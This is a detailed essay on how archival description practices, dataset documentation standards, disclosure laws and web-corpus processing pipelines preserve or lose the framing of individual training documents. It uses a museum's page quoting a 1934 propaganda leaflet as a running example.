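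Archivists also disagree about whose account of a document's origins should come first. Respect des fonds centres a description on whoever accumulated the papers. If the leaflet had survived in the party office's files instead of the Kellers', the party would be the creator, the description would begin with the party's history, and the Kellers might appear only as names on a list. Critics object that this rule hides people like the Kellers, who are the subjects of records but did not own them. The New York Public Library, in *Defining Archival Principles*, still keeps collections of different origin separate but acknowledges that the principle of provenance has roots in colonialism.

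Records in Contexts partly answers this criticism, because archivists can link the Kellers to the leaflet no matter who owned it. Community archives go further and let the people the records are about write the descriptions. Jo and Gebru describe Mukurtu, a system in which indigenous communities upload material, label it in their own vocabulary, mark what is sensitive and set rules for access. They also report the objection that opening contribution to more people lowers the quality of the data. Developers would face the same dispute if they labelled web pages by publisher, since a persecutor's site would carry the persecutor's description of itself.

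### Describing more with less

Few archives have the staff to describe every file, let alone every item. One university archivist who started work in 2003 found about 3,000 feet of material with no box lists, inventories or index terms. In "More Product, Less Process" (2005), the American archivists Mark Greene and Dennis Meissner argued that such backlogs kept growing because archivists processed papers in too much detail. They advised arranging and describing material only as far as users need, doing the minimum to preserve it, and letting people use it sooner. For large modern collections they proposed an average of four hours per cubic foot. Even at that rate, 3,000 cubic feet would take one full-time archivist about six years.

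Their article inspired grant initiatives and drew much praise, while criticism stayed mostly on blogs and mailing lists, according to Van Ness (2010). Van Ness faulted the survey behind the article and argued that processing habits were not the main cause of backlogs. Others worried about preserving the papers, and *A Defense of Preservation in the Age of MPLP* (2015) proposed ways to do so efficiently while maintaining access. Greene complained in 2010 that some archivists had reduced the method to leaving staples in, or had turned it into a single rule for every collection. By the time of the literature review *MPLP 10 Years Later*, archivists had extended the approach beyond backlogs to other work, including digital material.

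With minimal processing, the description of the Keller papers might stop at the first row of the table. The leaflet would be somewhere in three boxes of family papers. A historian who opened the boxes could still recover its meaning from the file it was in, if nobody had disturbed the order. Archivists can keep descriptions brief because respect des fonds and original order preserve much of the context without anyone having to write it down. A training corpus that shuffles its pages doesn't preserve context this way.

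Still, describing documents in groups is the archival practice that would best suit a web corpus. CLIR recommends it for the mass of digital information that no editor has checked, because it costs less than cataloguing each document and prompts readers to ask how authoritative a source is. One description could cover millions of pages on a site with a single purpose, such as a court's collection of judgments, but it would work poorly for a discussion site, where a threat, a joke and a report of a threat can appear on the same page.

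### What machine learning could borrow

Jo and Gebru set out to persuade machine-learning researchers that archives had already worked through many of their problems with data. They contrast the usual "laissez-faire" way of gathering web data with the "interventionist" approach of archives, and suggest borrowings in five areas:

- **Inclusivity:** Datasets should have mission statements that set out what they are for and whom they should represent.
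- **Consent:** Communities should be able to contribute material in their own terms and restrict its use.
- **Power:** Institutions should share data and costs through consortia, as libraries do.
- **Transparency:** Developers should record what they add or remove, and several people should review those decisions.
- **Ethics and privacy:** Data collection should become a full-time profession with enforceable codes of conduct.

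Jo and Gebru's case study is WebText, the corpus OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It contained about 8 million documents, which OpenAI found by following links from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. OpenAI left out Wikipedia and blocked some forums with sexual or offensive content. Jo and Gebru point out that OpenAI did not say which forums the links came from or when it collected them. They draft a mission statement for WebText and propose a second dataset of English from people who rarely write online, such as older and rural Americans.

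Most of these proposals concern the dataset as a whole. Like datasheets, which are standard questionnaires about how a dataset was made, they would help people decide what to collect and how to use it, but they would not give the model a label for each document. Following respect des fonds, a dataset could also keep each linked page with the post that linked to it, an improvement Jo and Gebru do not discuss. A Reddit user who links to an extremist pamphlet often says in the post whether they find it horrifying or inspiring. WebText took the linked page without the post, much as an archivist using older methods might have removed a newspaper cutting from its file.

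Jo and Gebru acknowledge several limits to the comparison. Machine-learning datasets are larger than archives, companies often build them for profit and keep them private, and careful selection gives power to whoever does the selecting. Web corpora are also selected, though less carefully, through filters such as WebText's three-upvote minimum, and nobody judges the individual documents. At the Hoover Institution's archives, a proposed acquisition has to fit a mission statement and a collecting policy. Archivists then assess its rarity and authenticity, and may still discard parts of it during processing.

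The shortage of trained describers is more serious. At one minute per document, describing WebText would take more than 130,000 hours, or about 67 years for one full-time employee, and developers now train on far larger corpora. Language models can do such work quickly, as Minder and colleagues showed when they scored about 500 million documents for harm. However, a model that reads only the text can only estimate where it came from, whereas the museum recorded who gave it the Keller papers when it received them. Archivists also have to guess when papers reach them in disorder, but they can record that they guessed. A developer could likewise store with each label whether it came from the publisher, the crawler or a model's estimate.

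Archives also differ from training corpora in how readers use the descriptions. A historian can look up the leaflet's file, doubt the archivist's account and compare it with other sources, while a language model in training has only the descriptions that developers put in its input.

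## Datasheets, data cards and disclosure laws

Since 2018, machine-learning researchers have proposed several standard forms for documenting a dataset, their equivalents of the archivist's description. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Most of these records describe a dataset only as a whole, like an archival catalogue that describes a fonds but not the files or items within it.

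### What each form asks for

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that every language dataset come with a statement of whose language it contains. They worried that software trained on one group's language would work badly for another group. In one case they cite, a program rated reviews of Mexican restaurants as more negative than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings, because it had learned to associate the word "Mexican" with negative words.

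A data statement explains why the texts were chosen, which variety of the language they are in, and who the speakers and annotators were. It also gives the genre, the topic and the "speech situation", which includes the time and place, the intended audience and whether the speakers edited their words. These questions come closer to recording how a text was framed than anything in the later forms. For the 1934 leaflet, the audience would be the townspeople and the genre would be propaganda, while for the museum's web page, the audience would be visitors to the site and the genre would be local history.

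A data statement gives one set of answers for the whole dataset, which suits a collection of interviews much better than a web crawl. Bender and Friedman acknowledge that precise information about speakers may be unavailable for web text. A data statement can still reveal a good deal about a narrower collection. One of Bender and Friedman's worked examples covers about 19,000 tweets that other researchers had labelled for hate speech. Those researchers had found tweets by searching for contentious terms, some of which came from members of feminist Facebook groups. Anyone reusing the tweets would want to know this, because such a search can return both abuse and replies that quote the abuse.

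In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) modelled their proposal on the datasheets used in electronics, which list a component's characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their version is a questionnaire about why the creators made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) puts the number of questions at over fifty.

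One question asks whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening if viewed directly, and if so, why. For a web corpus, "yes, some pages contain hate speech" would be a truthful answer, and it would cover both the museum and the party. Another question asks whether the dataset makes relationships between its items explicit. The answer could be yes for a corpus that kept each linked page with the post that linked to it.

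Gebru and colleagues want people to write datasheets by hand, because thinking about the answers may lead them to change what they collect. They also state that datasheets are not intended for data provenance, which database researchers had already studied as a separate problem.

For *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) worked with 12 teams at a large technology company to design a more readable dataset summary. Their template covers 31 themes, including the original sources of the data, known biases, and what typical and unusual examples look like. Each theme has questions at three levels of detail. For hateful language, the questions might be whether the dataset contains any, then how much and of what kinds, and finally why the creators kept it. Teams found the most detailed questions hardest because the answers depended on knowledge people had never put into words.

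All three kinds of document consist mostly of ordinary prose, which software can't easily process, as Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*. Croissant, a format introduced in *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024), puts the description in a structured file instead. Its four layers cover general information such as the dataset's name and version, the files that hold the data, how those files divide into records and fields, and what the fields mean. A training program can use the structured file to load the data directly.

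MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) adds twenty properties for responsible AI to the consortium's Croissant format. They cover matters such as data collection, known biases and limitations, and annotator demographics. None of them records whether a text is a quotation, a story or a satire.

### A data card for a corpus with the museum's page in it

Suppose that a university group builds a web corpus and that the museum's page about the 1934 leaflet is in it. A short data card for this invented corpus, using some of the themes from the template by Pushkarna and colleagues, might look like this:

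| Theme | Answer |
|---|---|
| Publisher | A university research group |
| Motivation | To pretrain English language models for research |
| Original source | A public crawl of the web, January to June 2025 |
| Size | 200 million pages from 9 million sites |
| Selection | Pages that a classifier rated as fluent English prose |
| Processing | Software removed menus, advertisements and duplicate pages |
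| Risks | A classifier flagged 1.5 percent of pages for hateful or threatening language. The group kept them. |
| Known patterns | News and shopping sites are overrepresented |
| Examples | Typical: a recipe for leek soup. Unusual: a page that repeats one telephone number 400 times. |
| Licence | Open for the compilation. Each page keeps its own terms. |

This is a fairly good card. A developer could learn from it that the corpus is unsuitable for a model of spoken English, or that it needs more filtering before use in a product for children. But the card gives no information about the museum's page, which is one of 200 million pages and, if the classifier flagged it, one of 3 million flagged pages.

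If the group replaced the museum's page with an admirer's page that reproduces the same leaflet and praises it, every answer on the card would still be true. The card would also stay the same if the software misclassified the curator's opening sentence as part of a menu and deleted it, leaving the leaflet with no introduction.

Only the examples row can show a single document. If the group chose the museum's page as its unusual example and explained why the leaflet was there, the card would describe the framing of that page but not of the other 199,999,999.

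### Missing and mistaken entries

Even simple facts about datasets are often missing or wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets, and traced where the text came from, who had compiled it and under what licence. On popular hosting sites, more than 70 percent of the datasets had no stated licence, and error rates were above 50 percent. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, 66 percent of the analysed licences were listed in the wrong category of permitted use, often because the site showed a more permissive licence than the dataset's author had intended.

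Searching papers, code repositories and the authors' pages reduced the share of datasets without a known licence from over 72 percent to 30 percent. In many cases, then, the information existed but had not been passed on with the data. Mahari and colleagues describe how developers repeatedly repackage datasets into larger collections and then treat each collection as a single unit, a problem archivists also had with merged papers.

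A licence is about the easiest provenance to record, since the author chooses it and it fits in one field. Recording framing takes judgment, and mistakes carry less legal risk than licence errors do. If people copied framing labels between datasets as carelessly as they copy licences, the framing labels would probably be no more accurate than the licence labels.

Pushkarna and colleagues saw that teams often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of using the blank template, which saved time but left answers that were identical and wrong. Teams also deleted questions that seemed irrelevant and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure, so readers can't tell whether a question does not apply or nobody knows the answer.

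Model cards, the equivalent documents for trained models, have similar gaps. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2 percent of models there had a model card. The existing cards varied widely in structure and content.

Croissant has spread much further, partly because hosting sites can produce much of the file from information they already hold. Akhtar and colleagues counted over 400,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions in 2024, and MLCommons (2026) reports 700,000. These totals don't show how much the descriptions contain. The format requires basic facts, such as a name, a description, a creator, a date and a licence, but the responsible-AI properties are an optional extension. A Croissant file can also repeat a wrong licence,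 which software will then act on.

Documenting a dataset fully by hand takes too much work for most datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides complete datasheets for three popular datasets and much shorter "data briefs" for the rest, because full datasheets would not scale with limited resources. Archivists with backlogs made the same choice when they adopted minimal processing.

### Disclosure laws in Europe and California

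Developers also have reasons to keep good records private. Gebru and colleagues warned that a datasheet could expose an organisation to legal risk, and Mahari and colleagues say developers now disclose less about their sources because of growing scrutiny over copyright. Two laws push developers to disclose more.

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025, sets out the form providers must use, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline".

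Blankvoort and colleagues describe the template as a six-page document in three parts. The first part identifies the provider and the model and broadly describes the types of data. The second and longest part covers sources by kind, including public datasets, private datasets, pages the provider crawled, user data and synthetic data. The last part covers how the provider respected limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content. According to the Act's introductory text, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. The Commission also tried to protect providers' confidential business information.

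The template's question about illegal content is the closest it has to a question about framing. A filter for incitement must either keep or remove the museum's copy of the leaflet, and a provider could explain how the filter distinguishes that copy from the party's. But a general description of the filter would not show whether it removed a particular page.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and enforcement is due to start a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market. Blankvoort and colleagues were also unsure how the rules apply when a developer modifies an older model that has no summary. The summary may then describe only the last part of the training data.

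A search in January 2026 found no published summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that did not mention the law. All five were graded against 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative, got the best grades, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The Phi-4 document got a D and an F. Its answer to a question about whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data was that the company follows the relevant laws on personal information.

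These grades measure how well a document meets the template's requirements, not how much it discloses. Bria AI, for example, scored well with a model trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little detail.

California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, also known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites, covering 12 categories of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by an advocacy group that supports the law, lists the main ones:

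- the sources or owners of the datasets, and their purpose
- the amount of data, when the developer collected it and when the developer first used it
- whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data
- how the developer processed it

The law applies to generative AI systems that developers have made publicly available to Californians since January 2022, so it leaves out older systems and purely internal ones. CAIDP notes that the law doesn't require developers to publish a model's weights, source code or every detail of its design.

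Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. It argued that the law forces companies to reveal trade secrets, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague. On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker points out that this ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In a brief filed there on 22 July, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argued that large companies control nearly all information about how they build AI systems. CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later in the year.

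OpenAI and Anthropic have published disclosures under the California law. A company might report in these categories that it used public web pages from certain years, some of them under copyright. Even if it also named the museum's website, readers would not learn what its software had done with the curator's comments.

### One description for millions of documents

The forms and the laws are of limited use for teaching a model about framing, because they describe whole datasets rather than individual documents and are written for people, not models.

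*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations register no training dataset without a datasheet, and describes datasheets as working "at dataset granularity". The intended readers are people who decide whether and how to use the data. Pushkarna and colleagues call these readers "agents", by which they mean reviewers, engineers and other staff, not AI systems.

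Pasting the data card before every document in training would not remove the second limit, because a label that never varies carries no information about which document follows it. If one dataset contained both the novel and the manual from the earlier example, the same card would precede both, so the model's predictions would stay the same.

If the novels were in one dataset and the manuals in another, the dataset's name would work as well as a label on each document. Developers often train on a mixture of datasets, and some of these are fairly uniform, such as a collection of public-domain fiction. For these, a tag with the dataset's name would be useful and easy to add. It would be least useful for general web crawls, where quoted, sincere and fictional threats all carry the same tag.

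MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) describes version 1.1 of the format, which adopts the PROV vocabulary that archivists can also use. The format lets creators attach provenance to a whole dataset, a file, a field or an individual value. In one example, each label on an image comes with details of the person who assigned it.

A web corpus could use the same mechanism to record framing. One field might contain the text of the museum's page, another the label "quotes propaganda as evidence", and a third the name of the person or program that made this judgment. The responsible-AI specification allows a record as small as a sentence, so the curator's sentences and the leaflet's could have separate labels. A training program could then read these fields and include them in the model's input.

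But Croissant only describes where such fields are and what they mean. Somebody still has to choose the categories and fill them in for every page or sentence. MLCommons names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, among the adopters of version 1.1. This shows that the format can describe data on that scale, but not that each page in the archive has a record of its framing.

### Auditing, consent and choosing what to label

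Dataset records are still worth keeping, partly because outsiders need them to check what developers claim. CAIDP argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that without information about the data, nobody can tell whether a developer has removed it. A published summary at least commits the developer to a claim that auditors could test if they also had access to the data or a reliable way to search it. The summary does not prove the claim, and Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not meant to verify what a dataset contains.

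Records can also show whether anyone asked for permission. A datasheet includes questions about whether the people in the data knew it was being collected, whether they consented and whether they can withdraw consent. For a web corpus the answers are usually no, because, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge, people who assemble data from websites often have no way of asking. Recording those answers is still useful. The Kellers' granddaughter may have agreed to let the museum show her family's papers to visitors without expecting a company to train a model on them. If the museum published its pages as a dataset, it could state in a Croissant file that it allows only non-commercial research, and a developer's software could exclude the pages automatically.

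A good record can also help developers decide which pages are worth labeling. Suppose the university group checks 500 of the flagged pages by hand and finds that 140 of them, or 28 percent, quote hateful language in order to report or condemn it. If the sample is representative, the same is true of about 840,000 of the 3 million flagged pages. A developer who deleted every flagged page would lose them, including perhaps the museum's. The figure doesn't show which pages these are, but it is a reason to label the flagged 1.5 percent first.

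The labels would then need their own documentation. Bender and Friedman ask for annotators' backgrounds because these affect how annotators understand what they read, and judgments about satire or condemnation are likely to vary in the same way. MLCommons gives the example of DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that many people from different groups rated for safety. The dataset records differences between raters as information rather than errors.

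Documentation can also expose labels that are too uncertain to use. One team that worked with Pushkarna and colleagues wrote a data card for a set of photographs, and reported that nearly 40 percent of the labels for people's apparent age were "unknown". Reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable and asked what criteria the annotators had used. Developers who label web pages for framing should expect many unknowns too, especially where a page reproduces a leaflet without comment.

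## What survives from a web page to a training set

Before developers can label the museum's page, they have to know how much of it remains after processing. Most large open corpora start from Common Crawl, which has collected more than 250 billion web pages over 18 years, according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025). Software then turns each page into plain text, discards most of the pages, removes duplicates and cuts the remaining text into pieces of fixed length. Any of these steps can separate the 1934 leaflet from the curator's explanation.

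### From crawl record to plain text

Common Crawl stores its downloads in WARC, the standard file format for web archives. The record of the museum's page contains the page's address, the time of the download, an identifier, the technical headers the server sent and the page's complete HTML. HTML is the code that labels the parts of a page. It can mark the leaflet as a block quotation and the line under a scanned image as a caption. On a forum, its structure can show which post a reply answers.

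Next, a program called an extractor converts the HTML to plain text and tries to leave out menus, advertisements and other clutter. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these programs:

- jusText divides a page into blocks and judges each block by its length, its share of links and how many very common words it contains. The corpus Nemotron-CC uses it.
- Trafilatura also follows rules, but aims to keep lists, tables and comments as well as full sentences. FineWeb uses it.
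- Resiliparse applies simple rules about HTML tags and is built for speed. DCLM uses it.

Two other open corpora, C4 and Dolma, took the plain text that Common Crawl itself provides.

On the museum's page, the leaflet is a long block of ordinary sentences, so jusText would probably keep it. A caption such as "Leaflet, local party office, 1934" is short and contains no common words, so jusText might well remove it. Even when an extractor keeps all the words, it usually drops the tags around them. The block quotation becomes an ordinary paragraph, so readers have to work out where the party's words end and the curator's resume. A forum thread becomes a series of paragraphs in which a threat, a quotation of the threat and an angry reply may all seem to come from one person.

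Researchers have measured this kind of damage for tables and code. Li and colleagues trained models on a mixture in which one fifth of the data came from pages with tables, then tested them on questions about tables. The model scored 11.9 percent when Resiliparse had extracted those pages, 3.7 percent with Trafilatura and 1.6 percent with jusText, which generally removes tables. *AICC* (2025) introduces an extractor that is a machine-learning model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the code blocks it extracted had a similarity of 0.91 to the correct text, compared with 0.13 for Trafilatura and 0.06 for Resiliparse. Quotations depend on their tags in much the same way, though these tests did not cover them.

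The extractor also affects which pages get into the corpus, because later filters are applied to the extracted text. When Li and colleagues ran the same filters on the output of all three extractors, 61 percent of the pages that passed did so with only one extractor. A museum's page can therefore be missing from a corpus only because of the choice of extractor.

### Filters and duplicates

Most web pages never reach a model. The table shows how many remained after each step when Hojel and colleagues built Essential-Web, a corpus of 24 trillion tokens.

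| Step | Pages left, in billions |
|---|---|
| All downloads from 101 crawls | 248.4 |
| Remove exact copies within each crawl | 168.7 |
| Remove exact copies across crawls | 91.7 |
| Remove near-copies within each crawl | 70.5 |
| Remove pages that are not in English | 34.8 |
| Remove pages of low quality | 23.6 |

The quality filter rejects pages that have fewer than 50 words or repeat themselves too much. It also rejects any page with more than ten words from a public list of obscene terms, unless the page looks like mathematics or code. This rule applies regardless of who is speaking, so if the leaflet repeated a listed slur often enough, the filter would remove the museum's page along with the party's.

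To find exact copies, the software computes a short number, called a hash, from each page's text. Pages with identical text have the same hash, and the software keeps only one of them. Removing duplicates this way can make a bad extraction worse. Suppose an admirer has also put the leaflet online, and the extractor has stripped the curator's comments from one page and the admirer's praise from the other. Both pages now contain only the leaflet, so the software keeps one copy, with either the museum's address or the admirer's.

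Near-copies need a measure of similarity. The usual one, s, is the number of short word sequences that two pages share, divided by the number of different sequences in both pages together. If the museum's page has 300 words of leaflet and 100 by the curator, and the admirer's page has the same 300 words and 30 of praise, s is roughly 300 / 430, or 0.70. Comparing every pair of pages directly would take far too long. Hojel and colleagues instead used a method called MinHash, which gives each page a set of short codes. For any one code, the probability that two pages match is s. The researchers arranged 126 codes in 14 groups of nine and treated two pages as near-copies if all nine codes matched in at least one group. The probability of this is:

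1 − (1 − s^9)^14

For the museum's page and the admirer's, s is about 0.43. If the curator had written only 20 words and the admirer 10, s would be 0.91 and the software would almost certainly discard one of the pages, with nothing in the calculation to favour the museum's. Pages with the shortest framing are therefore the most likely to lose it this way.

Removing copies also helps safety, since the model trains on the leaflet fewer times. But some developers later put copies back. FineWeb-2-HQ, which supplied part of the training data for the Swiss model Apertus, includes up to eight copies of good documents that were common on the web. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 68 percent of the documents in the dataset's main European portion were exact duplicates. If the admirer's page had survived instead of the museum's, putting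 copies back could multiply the admirer's praise without restoring the curator's comments. A developer could avoid part of the problem by storing the addresses of all discarded copies with the one that remains.

### Cutting documents into sequences

Cutting documents to a fixed length can occasionally separate the leaflet from the curator's introduction. If a developer joins all documents end to end and cuts the result every 8,192 tokens, the length Gao and colleagues used, the chance that a cut falls inside the leaflet's roughly 400 tokens is about 400 / 8,192, or 5 percent.

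The problem is much worse for long documents. A novel of 120,000 tokens fills at least 15 sequences, and its title page is in only one of them. If a poisoner explains his methods in chapter 12, the prose is the model's only evidence that the text is fiction. Repeating a short label at the start of every sequence would solve this. A trillion tokens make about 122 million sequences, so a ten-token label on each would add only 1.2 billion tokens, or 0.12 percent.

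Joining documents also puts unrelated text before the leaflet. If a thriller precedes the museum's page in a sequence, the model may use it as context. Developers can prevent this by blocking attention between documents, so that the model uses only earlier tokens from the same document. Gao and colleagues found that this made training a 1.6-billion-parameter model 25 percent faster and improved the results of ordinary training.

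### The fields that remain

Open corpora keep some of the crawl metadata with the text. FineWeb lists each page's WARC identifier, URL, download date, crawl, original file, language and length in tokens. FineWeb-2 adds the number of near-copies found. Dolma's format has an identifier, a source name, dates and room for further metadata, and DCLM keeps many of the WARC headers. Hojel and colleagues describe the metadata of earlier web corpora as often "just the URL and a handful of quality scores". None of these fields shows who wrote a passage or whether the page quotes it.

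The WARC identifier may be the most valuable of these fields because it leads back to the original HTML. Li and colleagues used it and the download date to match different extractions of the same page. A developer who wanted to restore block quotations and captions to an existing corpus could use the identifiers to find the pages in Common Crawl's files and extract them again.

Essential-Web identifies a document by the hash of its text. This is convenient for finding copies, but the hash is the same wherever the text appeared, and changing one character produces a different hash. A corpus that aims to record provenance needs the WARC identifier, which shows which download the text came from, even if it also uses hashes.

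### Why an address says little about framing

A page's URL is the easiest provenance to use, since nearly every web corpus records it. For some sites, it is also good evidence of framing. Gao and colleagues' list of the 50 most common sites in DCLM includes fanfiction.net, which publishes almost only fiction, and Stack Overflow, which consists of programming questions and answers.

Other sites on the list are harder to label. Urban Dictionary mixes real definitions with jokes and insults, and Wikipedia quotes propaganda in articles that explain it. Reddit's NoSleep forum hosts first-person horror stories, and under its rules, readers are supposed to respond as if the stories were true. Only the full address, which includes the forum's name, distinguishes these stories from sincere confessions elsewhere on the site.

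An address shows where the crawler found a copy of the text, which may not be where the text first appeared. If a blogger reposts the museum's page, the curator's words appear under the blogger's address.

Addresses can also change owners. If the museum closes and stops paying for its domain name, a gambling company could buy the name because other sites still link to it. Pages from the same address would then be local history in one crawl and casino advertising in another. The download date helps distinguish them only if someone has also recorded when the site changed hands.

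The party's modern sympathisers could also deliberately mislead by registering a domain name that sounds like a museum's and publishing the leaflet there. A label based on the name would then present their propaganda as history. They could not simply insert the real museum's address into the record, because the crawler records the address it visited.

Developers could write descriptions of the most common sites by hand to correct some of these errors. In DCLM, the most common 2 percent of sites, each with more than roughly 100 pages, supply about 65 percent of the text. The remaining 35 percent comes from sites so small and numerous that only software could label them.

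### Labels for topic and format

Classifiers can label a page from its text instead of its address. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a tool called WebOrganizer to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format. The formats include creative writing, news articles, personal blogs, comment sections and legal notices. Such labels would distinguish the novel from the manual in the earlier example, but probably not the museum's page from the admirer's, since both could be nonfiction writing about history. The researchers suggest that future versions could allow several labels for documents that do not fit neatly under one.

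Hojel and colleagues extended this approach to all 23.6 billion documents in Essential-Web. They had Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, label about 100 million pages. They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on those labels that was 50 times as fast. The small model assigns labels in 12 categories, including subject, WebOrganizer's formats, reasoning depth and signs of bad extraction, and can add a second label in each.

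To test the labels, they compared them with labels from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a score called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On a random sample of 2,017 pages, the small model scored 0.88 for identifying the kind of page, using WebOrganizer's formats, but only 0.48 for noticing missing content and 0.27 for noticing extraction errors. A developer could therefore not rely on it to find leaflets that had lost their introductions.

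*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed scheme so far. The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to describe documents in 57 languages by 18 properties. They have released descriptions of more than three billion documents from corpora such as FineWeb-2 and Nemotron-CC. Each description includes the document's identifier from the original corpus, so developers can add the description to the document without processing the text again. On 3,000 test documents, the largest model scored 0.779 for overall agreement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

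Some of these properties come close to recording how a document is framed. The instructions for the safety label distinguish discussing a harmful topic for education from promoting it. The museum's page might get "mild concerns", which covers historical discussions of sensitive topics, while the party's own page would be "harmful". But the label only measures severity, so it would not show whether a page with mild concerns quotes propaganda or merely contains swearing. The "creative" label for content is also too broad, because it covers both short stories and film reviews, even though a reviewer who describes a murder in a film is making sincere statements about the film.

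The property that best suits the museum's page is a free-form description, written as one sentence of under 100 characters. It could read "Museum page presenting a 1934 boycott leaflet as evidence of persecution", which covers the source, the quoted document and the reason for quoting it. Idahl and colleagues left this property out of their accuracy tests because it has no fixed set of answers. They have not yet tested whether choosing training data by any of the 18 properties produces a better model.

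The commercial models that supplied training labels sometimes refused to process pages with harmful content, so people had to label a small number of these pages by hand. Any project to record how harmful text is framed would need models that do not refuse to process it.

### Telling quoted harm from sincere harm

General-purpose labels do not directly measure whether a writer is using harmful words or mentioning them. Gligorić and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to make this distinction in pairs of harmful posts and replies that opposed them. GPT-4, the best of the three overall, misclassified 20 percent of the replies to hate speech and 23 percent of the replies to misinformation as uses, but only about 4 percent of the original posts as mentions. GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified fewer replies as uses, but it misclassified half of the original misinformation posts as mentions.

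These errors carried over into judgments of harm. GPT-4 wrongly labelled a reply as hate speech or misinformation in 4.5 percent of cases when it had correctly recognised the reply as a mention, and in 15.8 percent when it had mistaken the reply for a use. Explaining the difference between use and mention in the prompt reduced the errors. The models in this study are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better, but labelling billions of pages usually requires small, cheap models that are less capable than the best ones.

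*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a model for whole web pages, called HarmFormer. It has 149 million parameters and takes up to 1,024 tokens. It checks for five kinds of harm, such as self-harm or hate and violence, and gives each page one of three labels for each kind. "Safe" pages have nothing to do with the harm, "topical" pages discuss or report it, and "toxic" pages promote it. HarmFormer should label the museum's page topical and the party's toxic. This is one of the few large-scale schemes with a category for quoted harm.

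For toxic pages overall, HarmFormer had a precision of 0.88, meaning that 88 percent of the pages it labelled toxic were toxic according to the reference labels. Its recall was 0.81, meaning that it found 81 percent of the toxic pages. The combined score, F1, was 0.85. For hate and violence, however, precision was 0.59, recall was 0.44 and F1 was 0.51. Most of the pages it wrongly labelled toxic in this category only reported harm, such as news articles repeating somebody's hateful statement.

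Even these figures may be too favourable. The reference labels came from GPT-4o, which had an F1 score of 0.83 for toxic pages when checked against human experts on 491 pages. The test set also contained a smaller share of safe pages than the web does. On an ordinary crawl, HarmFormer would process many more harmless pages that it could wrongly flag, so its precision would probably be lower.

The reliability of a classifier's labels also depends on the balance between quoted and sincere harm. Mendu and colleagues classed between 2.1 and 4.1 percent of pages in large web corpora as toxic and between 3.4 and 10.6 percent as topical. Suppose that 30,000 of a million pages promote harm and 70,000 discuss or report it, and that a classifier has the same error rates as GPT-4 did on hate speech. It would label about 28,700 of the harmful pages as uses, along with 14,000 pages that only mention harm,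 so a third of its "use" labels would be wrong. Of the 57,300 pages it labeled as mentions, only about 1,300, or 2 percent, would be mislabeled. The error rates come from short posts, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that developers could rely on a "mention" label much more than on a "use" label.

Wrong labels also matter on pages that developers keep. If the museum's page is labelled toxic, the model is trained on the curator's comments as if they were propaganda. The opposite mistake is rarer in this example but may do more harm, because it presents the party's own page to the model as responsible discussion.

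### Searching a finished corpus

Developers can sometimes find the pages that matter by searching a corpus instead of classifying all of it. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built a search index for 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus. Building and testing it took less than 0.1 percent of the computing power used to train the models. Infini-gram, an earlier index that covered up to 4.6 trillion tokens, finds only exact matches, while the new index can also allow for small differences in wording and combine several conditions.

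With such an index, a researcher could search for "Write down the names of those who do" and find the surviving copies of the leaflet in the indexed data. A person or a large model could then read each page and record how it presents the leaflet. Auditors could also use the index to check a developer's claim to have removed a particular document.

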